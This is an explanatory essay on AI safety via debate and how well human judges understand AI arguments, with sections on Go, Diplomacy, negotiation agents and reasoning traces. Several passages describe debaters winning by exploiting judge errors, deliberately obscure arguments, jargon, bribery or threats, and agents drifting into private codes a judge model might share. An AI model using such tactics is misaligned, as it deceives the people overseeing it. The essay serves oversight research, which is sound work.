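# Human comprehensibility of AI arguments in debates judged by people

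## How AI debate works and what the judge has to understand

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue about a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict supplies the reward in training. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to train systems whose work they cannot assess unaided. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the method can be no better than the verdicts that the arguments lead judges to reach. How much a judge has to understand to reach a good verdict is not obvious, partly because "understand" can mean several things.

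### Outputs that people cannot rate

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers to a prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Ratings are an imperfect stand-in for correctness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can also reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with the rater's own views. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones at all, this training produces models that merely sound truthful.

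Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they go well. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In harder tasks, the behaviour is too complicated to follow, or the answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but deciding whether the alleged flaw is real may be just as hard, so someone has to look for flaws in the criticism, and so on. In debate, the two systems continue this process by objecting to each other until the person has enough information to decide.

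Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the common idea behind scalable oversight methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Debate is one such method, based on the assumption that an opponent with something to gain will find the easier problem for the judge.

### The protocol

The simplest version has five steps.

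1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train debaters by having an AI judge vote eight times on each debate. One side's score is the share of votes it won, *r*, and the other side's is 1 − *r*, so a debater that wins six of the eight votes scores 0.75 and its opponent scores 0.25.

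In a zero-sum debate, a debater always gains by exposing the other's falsehood, provided the judge accepts the exposure. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters were instead rewarded when both seemed honest, they could settle on a consistent pair of lies, since nobody has an independent definition of honesty to hold them to.

Developers can train debaters by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues use a single model for both debaters, with different prompts. Self-play keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

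In the original design, debaters don't have to lie, because both may defend the same answer if both expect it to win. The debate is part of training. Once training is over, developers can stop after step 2 and take the system's answer, so the person who uses it may never read an argument for it. The system may still simulate a debate internally to improve its answer.

AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge.

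### One holiday, one line of argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a person who asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The judge would find this answer hard to rate on its own, because they don't know whether a better destination exists. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped reading here would choose it. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of this, and Alaska now looks like the better answer. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali looks better again. If Alice has no reply that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

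The example shows why the debate does not end when the judge feels certain. The judge could have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three, each time without knowing what came next.

Alice could have argued against Bali because of the heat instead of the passport, Bob could have answered differently, and each alternative would have allowed further replies. All the possible exchanges form a tree, and the full reason why one destination is better than the other is spread across the whole tree, which is too large for anyone to read. With ten options for each statement, a six-statement debate could go a million ways, and the judge would see only one of them.

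The single line of argument that the judge sees can still be good evidence about the rest, because each debater picks its moves to win. Suppose Alice is arguing for a trip to Alaska over Bali, and is skilled enough to foresee which objections will succeed. If Bali's heat had been a winning objection, she would have raised it. She raised the traveller's passport instead and lost, so the judge has some reason to think that her other objections would also have failed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) spells out one of the lines she didn't use. Alice says that Bali is far too hot, and her opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but her opponent points out that it is January, and Alice loses again.

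The judge can rely on a single path only if the debaters stick to it. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost immediately, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule is unnatural between people, who are supposed to learn from each other as they talk. They argue that it is meant for fully trained debaters, who would have opened with their best answer.

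A win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms, as the researcher Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021). If Alice had overlooked a decisive objection to Bali, the judge would have read the same four statements and reached the same verdict, but would have had much less reason to trust it.

### The central claim

Skilled debaters will use whatever arguments win. Whether truthful arguments win depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope training will settle with both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can and looking for details the other missed. This would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing its strategy alone.

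Intuitively, lying in a debate should be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent can choose where to attack and needs to demonstrate only one flaw to win. In ordinary competitive debating, debaters lose credit for each argument they leave unanswered. In AI debate, a liar cannot hide one bad argument among nine good ones, at least if the judge applies the one-flaw rule. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge might not. If a debater makes an emotionally convincing point and the opponent shows that another of the debater's points was misleading, the judge may go on believing the convincing one.

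Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge as well as the debaters. A debater refutes a lie by getting the judge to reject it, so a true and relevant objection fails if the judge cannot understand it. Liu and colleagues likewise observe that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Suppose the judge is a traveller who is convinced that passports always take months. Bob's reply about the expedited service is correct, but he loses the debate. Lying to this judge about passports is easier than refuting the lie, even though the debaters and the facts are the same as before. The traveller shows what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Irving and colleagues list it first among their reasons to worry.

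Michael and colleagues include this dependence in their reading of the claim, and so require that the most successful strategies lead judges to good, informed decisions rather than trick them, confuse them or drag the debate out indefinitely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term "judge hacking" for a debater winning by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

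Irving and Askell suggest that debate acts as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could still produce unbiased debates, but one who happily accepts statements that reinforce the bias could make the debates more biased. Their intuition is that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and backfires below it, and that this threshold might differ for every kind of question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It explicitly assumes that the judge is reliable, meaning that human input rewards correct answers often enough over the questions that people actually judge.

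### Four things "understanding" can mean

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs (2024)* describes people's future ability to follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman AI as a key uncertainty. Following an argument and judging it accurately are two different achievements, and there are four distinct ones in the holiday debate.

To understand Bob's last reply, the judge has to know what an expedited passport service is and why it matters here. It matters because Alice's objection fails if the trip is more than two weeks away. An argument is comprehensible to a judge who can understand both what it means and how it bears on the question.

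A judge can understand a step in a debate without being able to check it. The traveller may fully understand the reply but have no way to find out whether the service really takes two weeks. Some statements have to be checkable, or the debate loses its connection to the facts. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. A judge can also check a step without understanding it well. A traveller with only a hazy idea of what "expedited" involves can still find the two-week figure on the passport office's website.

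Irving and colleagues describe a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to a single inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who has never met any of these terms can see that the conclusion follows if the premises hold. But the judge has verified only the inference, and the premises stand because both debaters accept them. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

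Following the whole exchange takes memory as well as comprehension. The judge has to remember that the passport was an objection to Bali, that Bob's reply removes it, and that removing it restores the earlier comparison, in which Bali was ahead. Someone who read only the last two statements would learn that the passport is no obstacle, but not which destinations are being compared or which one this favours. This is easy to follow with four statements, but Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred, in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. Formal results suggest that such a judge can be enough in principle, but they suspect that people judging this way would make more errors. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws a similar contrast for a person questioning a single model. Comparing two entries in a conference schedule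 is easy, while verifying a long proof in one pass may take more attention, knowledge or time than a reader has.

Finally, a judge can know which side is right. Suppose Bali is the better choice. After two statements, the judge favours Bali because it is warm. This is correct, but the judge has not yet considered the passport and would abandon the answer as soon as it was mentioned. After three statements, the judge is wrong, despite understanding every word, following the exchange from the start and perhaps being able to confirm the normal waiting time for a passport. After four, the judge is right again, with better grounds, but still knows nothing about jet lag or the price of the expedited service, both of which appear in the larger tree that Irving and Askell draw.

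Debate aims to produce correct verdicts while requiring the judge to understand and check only a modest amount. In the recursive versions that Buhl and colleagues describe, the debaters focus on one branch of the problem, and the judge rules only on the last sub-problem. A person could give a sound verdict on it without being able to explain why the original answer is true. That may be enough to train an honest system, but the person learns which answer to accept and little about the reasons for it. A spectator at a Go game may also not know why a move worked, but the rules determine the score regardless of what the spectator thinks.

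### Measuring whether the judge was right

To score the holiday judge, someone has to know independently that Bali was better. Experimenters call this known answer the ground truth, and judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Debate is meant for questions with no available ground truth, since developers who had the right answers could train on them directly. But measuring accuracy requires ground truth, so experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Experimenters also commonly assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, whereas in the original protocol the debaters choose their own answers. Accuracy covers only the last of the four kinds of understanding, so a judge who picks Bali for its warmth scores the same as one who worked through the passport dispute.

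Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for judges' accuracy in debates. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert who argues for one of two answers and has an even chance of defending the wrong one. They designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a person hears from one unreliable source and no one else has a reason to object. To keep the comparison fair, they let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge can receive the same amount of argument per round in either format.

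## Why a game can be won with moves nobody understands and a debate cannot

Researchers have drawn seemingly opposite lessons from comparing debate with board games. The IBM team that built a system to debate people used the comparison to explain why a debater, unlike a chess program, has to make sense to its audience. Irving and colleagues used Go to explain how people could judge systems whose moves they don't understand.

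### IBM's contrast between games and debate

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012. The system gave short speeches for one side of a motion, listened to an expert human debater argue the other side, and replied. IBM had already built machines that beat champions at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, explain why they saw debate as a different kind of challenge. They list four features of the games in which AI had succeeded:

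- A game has a clear winner, which gives reinforcement learning a reward to work with.
- Each move is clearly defined, and a program can often calculate how good it is.
- A system can use any tactic that wins, even if people cannot easily interpret its moves.
- Developers often have large amounts of structured data, such as records of complete games between people.

They argue that debate has none of these features. Language leaves so much room for interpretation that there is often no clear winner. Even if a program could instantly name the winner, a debate would have too many possible moves for the methods that solve games. There are also too few recorded debates to train on. They also find it "implausible to win a debate using a strategy that humans can fail to follow", especially when a human audience picks the winner.

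IBM had made the same point when it first showed Project Debater in public in 2018. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* says the system had to "adapt to human rationale" and offer lines of argument that people could follow, because the rules of debate come from a human culture of discussion. In KQED's *IBM computer proves formidable against 2 human debaters*, Ranit Aharonov, who managed the project, called those rules "far more open-ended" than a board game's.

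The points about data and the number of possible moves describe the technology of the time. Developers now train language models to debate by reinforcement learning, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The point about tactics is less dated because it depends on who decides the result rather than on what machines can do. But Slonim and colleagues make it in one sentence, as a judgement of what seems plausible.

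### How a novice can judge AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. A person would have to be about as strong as AlphaZero to judge a Go move it recommends. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that developers could not have trained AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, by rewarding each move that human experts approved of, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to them.

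Irving and colleagues suggest asking a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply to a move, then asking the first copy for its reply, and so on until the game ends. Even a novice can then tell who won, because the side with the higher score wins. They describe AlphaZero as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

The novice only needs to check that each move is legal and count the score. They can check the moves one at a time, without remembering the rest of the game. They also learn very little from this. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but may be unable to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in front of them. The amateur can reasonably infer that the winner is the better player, but cannot tell why.

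*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains AlphaZero's success in training in the same way. No person could tell it what to play next, but verifying who had won at the end was easy.

So the two uses of Go are compatible. Because a game of Go ends in a position that anyone can score, Slonim and colleagues are right that a game-playing system can ignore whether people understand its moves, and Irving and colleagues are right that people can judge the game anyway. Whether a debate can work the same way depends on whether its argument also ends in something anyone can score.

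### Arguments that end in something the judge can check

Some arguments can be reduced to a fact the judge can check. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge cannot. The debaters can say anything, but each can also show the judge one pixel of the actual photograph. Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat, and that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a small rectangle. Bob says that it shows a dog and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

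In a similar example, Kovařík and Carey identify three ways for such a dispute to end. A debater may contradict its own answer, contradict an earlier commitment, or make a claim specific enough for the judge to check. The judge can check a pixel just by looking at it, but has to understand what the debater said to catch a contradiction.

In the photograph game, the judge can easily check the final pixel but still needs to understand how it bears on the question. Unlike the score in Go, which defines who wins, the pixel is only evidence. The judge has to see why a patch without green at the bottom is more likely to be an eye than grass, and why an eye of that colour points to a cat.

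Other arguments have no obvious end. In one of its first public debates, Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise space exploration because it advances science and inspires young people. Its opponent, the Israeli debating champion Noa Ovadia, said there were better uses for the money, including research on Earth. The two sides could have looked up what past space programmes cost and discovered, and still disagreed about how much inspiration is worth. The only way to score such a debate is to have the audience vote on the motion.

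### What the reward depends on

The difference is easier to see in symbols. In a game, the moves lead to a final position *z*, and the rules turn this position into a reward:

reward = *f*(*z*)

In Go, *f* compares the players' scores. Two games that end in the same position, with the same captured stones, therefore earn the same reward whether or not anyone understood the moves.

In a debate, the judge reads a transcript *t* and gives a verdict *J*:

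reward = *J*(*t*)

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of debate, a "verifier" receives the question and everything both debaters have said, can consult human judgement on particular points, and then outputs a one or a zero.

*J*(*t*) does not include the facts, so Kovařík and Carey add them. In their model, the world is in some state *w*, which the debaters know and the judge does not. After the debate, the judge runs a single check on the world and gets a result, *e*(*w*). The reward is *u*(*t*, *e*(*w*)) and is again zero-sum. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one, and the debaters' rewards do not depend directly on it. Kovařík and Carey call a debate "truth promoting" if the winning answer is always correct when both debaters play optimally.

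The definitions imply that in every debate of this kind, the truth can affect the debaters' rewards only through something the judge knows or can check, however skilled the debaters are. Suppose Bali is the better holiday if the expedited passport service takes two weeks, and Alaska is better if it takes two months. If the judge cannot find out how long the service takes, the debaters can make the same statements in either case, with the same effect. The best strategies are therefore the same in both cases and lead to the same answers, which cannot be right in both.

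A debate behaves like a game when a check can settle the question. Kovařík and Carey treat a game of Go as a debate in which each move amounts to the claim "my strategy is the better one", and they put solving a system of equations in the same group. It is easy to establish who won these debates, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. They contrast these with the questions of where to eat tonight and which of two immigration policies is better for society, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

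### What a verdict rewards

Like truth, understanding does not appear in the formula, so a debater in training learns to be comprehensible only if this helps it win.

Some simple arithmetic shows when it does. Suppose the judge understands an argument with probability *c*. The argument wins with probability *g* if the judge grasps it and with probability *m* if the judge misses the point. Its overall chance of winning is

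*m* + *c*(*g* − *m*)

Making the argument clearer increases *c*, which improves the debater's chances only if *g* is larger than *m*. A sound argument might win 80% of the time when the judge understands it and 50% of the time otherwise. If the debater rewrites it so that the judge understands it nine times in ten instead of five, its chance of winning rises from 65% to 77%. A flawed argument might also win 50% of the time when the judge doesn't understand it, but only 20% when the judge does, because the judge then usually sees the flaw. The same rewriting would reduce its chance of winning from 35% to 23%, so the debater does better by keeping it hard to understand.

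These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that Slonim and colleagues have to assume that judges who cannot follow an argument always vote against it. In that case *m* is zero and clarity always helps, even when the argument is flawed. This is a reasonable assumption for an audience that gets lost in unfamiliar terms and sides with the other speaker. In at least two other cases, though, an argument can win without the judge understanding it.

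A judge may wrongly believe that they have understood an argument. Suppose the traveller hears that an expedited passport takes two weeks, thinks this answers the objection to Bali, and votes for Bali, forgetting that the flight leaves in ten days. They understood every word but not how it affected the question. The debater gets the same reward as if the traveller had really understood.

Judges may also be impressed by an argument they know they haven't understood. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, observes that readers of intellectual gurus all too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He attributes this partly to the readers' existing trust in the author. A judge might similarly trust an AI system known to be far more capable than any person. When one model plays both debaters, its reputation cannot favour either side, but the side that sounds more expert could still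 benefit. When Liu and colleagues added rhetorical devices such as needless jargon to one side of a debate, the verdicts of 369 people shifted towards that side by about nine percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong.

An opponent can make both strategies riskier by reminding the traveller of the flight date or translating the jargon into plain words. A judge who listens will then be less likely to reward the original argument. But the opponent's explanation also has to persuade the same judge, who may find it less interesting than the original argument.

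Even a judge who understands everything can reward the wrong debater. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debater could find a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribery or threats. Even a threat the debater couldn't carry out would succeed if the judge understood and believed it.

A judge can also understand a statement without understanding why the debater chose it. Suppose judges tend to be swayed by the last exact figure they hear, and training leads a debater to save its figures for its final statement. Each statement is clear, but nobody, including the developers, may know why this debater keeps winning. In this respect, debate is closer to Go than Slonim and colleagues suggest, because although a debater must affect the judge to win, it can win for reasons the judge would not recognise.

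Judging by people therefore penalises only those incomprehensible arguments that leave the judge lost and unpersuaded. It rewards real understanding only when judges are more likely to accept arguments they have really understood than arguments they haven't. Whether they are depends on the judge, the question and the opponent.

### Whether people know the rules of argument

*Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021) also relies heavily on the comparison with Go. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, at first thought debate was impractical because debates between people are not very good at reaching the truth, but he later decided that human debates were the wrong comparison. Any Go position can be treated as the question of who would win from there, and one game between sufficiently strong players is good evidence about all the games they did not play. Human debaters are too weak for a single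 exchange to provide such good evidence, but superhuman debaters might be strong enough, provided the judge applies a strict rule that whoever loses one line of argument loses the whole debate.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, replied that the Go example shows why debate is inadequate. Go is hard because simple rules produce an enormous number of possible games. People know the rules and how to count the score, and need help only with the search. For debate to work the same way on moral questions, people would have to be able to recognise a good argument when they see one. If their judgement has weak points, a powerful search for winning arguments will find them.

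Developers might try to repair the weak points, for example by giving judges computer assistants. Steiner answers that developers would then need to know which changes bring people's judgements closer to the standards those people would endorse on reflection. In his view, this is the hard part of the problem, and once someone has solved it, debate adds only "a fancy search for high-approval actions". He also doubts that debate is fair in the way that Go is. A Go player places one stone at a time and cannot rearrange the board so that the opponent can no longer win, but a debater might do the equivalent with an argument that changes how the judge thinks about the whole question.

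In the same discussion, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why more search makes such problems worse. He was writing about a single system whose sentences a person rates, but the reasoning also applies to a judge's verdicts. Let *V* be the real value of a sentence, *D* the error in its rating, and *U* = *V* + *D* the rating itself. Choosing the highest-rated sentence favours a high *D* as well as a high *V*. Suppose *V* and *D* are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero. If their variances are equal, a sentence rated 3 has an expected value of 1.5, and the rest is error. If the variance of *D* is ten times that of *V*, a sentence rated 11 has an expected value of only 1.

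In this simple case, the best-rated sentence is still better than average. But ratings may be far less reliable for some kinds of sentence than for others, which is dangerous because a wider search is more likely to find and select those kinds. Yudkowsky compares this with early search engines that ranked pages by how often they contained a word. Counting "omelet" was a good way to find omelet recipes until spammers filled their pages with the word. In Go, *D* is zero because the score is exactly what the players are meant to maximise, so searching harder only produces better play.

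An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the effect on a small scale. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They chose pixels with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in Go programs, with the classifier's output in place of the game score. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered fairly evenly. When the dishonest debater had to commit to one false digit at the start of the debate, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, but the successful lies were concentrated on two digits, 8 and 9. For example, a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8.

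The search had found a systematic judge error, meaning a predictable mistake that a debater can learn to exploit. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules partly caused it. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest debater could not refute an 8 by pointing to a blank space where an 8 would have a line. The experiment supports both sides. Debate made the judge much more accurate overall, but most of the lies that still succeeded exploited the judge's weak points, which are harder to identify in a person than in a classifier.

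Richard Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that human judgement must fail under enough pressure. He hoped that debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments, and that it would fail only after people had used it to find a better method. He had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

### Questions that are closer to Go

Rafael Harth pointed out that Steiner's objection concerned moral questions, and that developers could instead train debaters on physics and mathematics and eventually ask them for a provably secure alignment proposal. Steiner replied that deciding what counts as "aligned" is itself a moral question. But he was willing to suppose that someone had settled on a definition in words and built a system that might meet it, which left the question of whether a debate could establish that it did.

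Steiner said he didn't know. He thought the question would be more objective, but that some way of arguing might still win by what people would consider cheating. Watching debates between superhuman litigators could convince him otherwise, though he admitted this was a very high bar. Ngo was more interested in using debate to find promising ways of training a system than in using it to check a finished one.

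Harth's reply helps only up to a point, because a question can have an objective answer without giving the debate an objective end. The speed of a ball rolling down a slope does not depend on anyone's opinion, but if two debaters argue about it and nobody rolls the ball, the reward still depends on which derivation the judge finds more convincing. Richard Ngo notes that the physics problems in one set of debate experiments sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics. He suggests letting debaters make empirical predictions, and remarks that people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began to rely on predictions as well as argument. A prediction that the judge can test gives a debate about physics an objective end, like that of a game of Go.

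William_S, a commenter, imagined a system that outputs a mathematical proof one step at a time, with a person rating each step without seeing the earlier ones. He would not expect the system to learn to exploit the rater, because a proof can answer a harder question by using more steps rather than harder ones. He thought it was worth trying to divide other arguments this way but did not know whether it was possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the classic methods for efficiently checking a powerful system's work apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions. When the task is to do what people want, the main source of feedback is human judgement.

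People may not be dependable judges even on questions with checkable answers. Buhl and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often people answer such questions correctly and which systematic errors they make in which fields. In some parts of mathematics, developers can avoid the problem by having a program check the whole proof. No judge then has to understand the proof, but the system is also not rewarded for writing one that people can follow.

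## What systems trained on objective outcomes produce

When a rule or mechanical test decides the reward, a system can succeed without anyone understanding how, but the reward doesn't favour incomprehensible solutions either. How easily people can follow the result depends on the task, what they already know and which solution the system happens to learn. Developers have built enough of these systems, in games, negotiation, reasoning and mathematics, to see what they produce and how much work it takes to make it readable.

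### Go and chess

The best-known example is from 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised the Korean champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with its 37th move in the second game of their match. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that people still discuss the move as an example of superhuman knowledge. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, then improved through self-play, where only the result counted. But one famous move is weak evidence of how the system usually played, since people remember the moves that surprised them.

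AlphaZero is a better test of whether training on results alone leads to alien ideas, because it learned chess without seeing any human games and nothing in its training encouraged human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers could accurately detect many human chess concepts in the activity of its neural network, so it had apparently rediscovered much of what people already knew.

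Schut and colleagues looked for the rest. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores a tree of possible continuations. They compared the line it preferred with lines it had rejected. The network's activity at any position is a long list of numbers, *z*. They searched for another list, *v*, consisting mostly of zeros, such that at every step *t*

*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

Such a *v* picks out something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

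Two filters then removed most of the uninteresting candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that examples of it helped another AI system choose moves in similar positions. It also had to be new, which the researchers tested using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more closely than the patterns in human games could. This shows that a concept is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but some grandmasters might still know it.

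Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, gives their scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

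| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. The preprint describes no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Answers were counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could have scored better by learning to guess what AlphaZero would do.

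The players' comments are better evidence that they understood. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose works. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained the point of the provocation in ordinary chess terms. Other positions remained difficult even with the solution, and players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one.

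The researchers made AlphaZero more readable without weakening its play, because they did not change the system itself. The work required a new method for extracting concepts and many hours from some of the world's best players, each of whom studied only three or four concepts. The researchers had also selected these concepts for being teachable, which would have excluded any that people can't learn. The study therefore doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people.

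### Games that need a partner

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. The rules determine the result, as in Go. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they must work out each other's intentions from the moves.

The AI system DORA learned no-press Diplomacy without human data. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), it was superhuman with two players, but in the full seven-player game it played poorly with anyone other than copies of itself. This makes sense, because confusing the opponent can only help in a two-player game, but in the full game a system that confuses a potential ally may lose that ally's support.

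The remedy was to penalise the system for straying from human play. Let π be the system's policy, meaning the probability it gives each move, and let τ be the policy of a second model trained to imitate people. The system then maximises

expected score − λ · KL(π‖τ)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. In the simplest case, the best policy plays each move *a* with probability proportional to τ(*a*) · exp(value of *a* / λ).

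For example, suppose people play move A 60% of the time and move B 1% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 points more. If λ is 0.1, the system still plays A about 22 times as often as B. If λ is 0.02, it plays B about 2.5 times as often as A. With a suitable λ, the system chooses surprising moves only when they are worth enough more than the expected ones.

In Diplomacy, systems with the penalty could predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, while playing much better. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of these systems had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

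Even with an objective score, comprehensibility therefore matters whenever the score depends on how people respond along the way. But the penalty only makes the system's moves more like the ones people would make, and people can predict a move without knowing the reason for it.

A system's language also depends on the partner it trains with. Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained systems to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of objects. Each object was worth a different number of points to each negotiator, and the final division determined the reward. Systems trained for points negotiated better than systems trained only to imitate human dialogue. But when both negotiators learned at the same time, their wording drifted away from English, because the reward didn't depend on using English as long as the other negotiator responded usefully. Lewis and colleagues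 prevented this by training one negotiator against a fixed partner that imitated people. They left the problem of making the wording more varied "without diverging from human language" to future work.

Debaters trained by self-play have to convince a third party, which should make them less likely to drift in the same way. A private code cannot sway a human judge who doesn't know it, at least not through its meaning. But a judge model trained alongside the debaters might learn the code too.

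### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers train many of these models by rewarding correct final answers. This reward is the same for two traces that end in the same answer, even if a person can follow only one of them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost entirely in this way and described the results in January 2025. Programs checked its final answers to problems in mathematics and coding, and a small extra reward made it put its reasoning between markers. It became much better at solving the problems, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on thousands of readable examples. It also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of the trace's words that were in the intended language. DeepSeek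 reported that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but kept the reward because people preferred the more readable traces.

This evidence is more direct than the evidence from games, because DeepSeek compared training with and without one reward. But that reward only measures how much of a trace is in the target language, and a trace entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

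Researchers have since tried to measure how readable traces are, and their results seem to conflict. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) used an AI grader to score the traces of four models on difficult tasks. All four, including DeepSeek-R1, scored above 99% for legibility, and no trace scored below 50%. Three of the models scored slightly lower, about 95% to 98%, for including all the reasoning that the answer required. DeepSeek-R1 had received the extra training to make it readable, so its high score is consistent with what the company found in R1-Zero.

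In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), researchers trained models on several kinds of trace and asked people to rate the traces. Models trained on R1's traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least predictable, comprehensible and faithful, and the most tiring and frustrating to read. People found correct traces generated by a simple algorithm easiest to understand, but these improved the models least. Summaries of R1's traces were easier for people than the originals, but models learned less from them.

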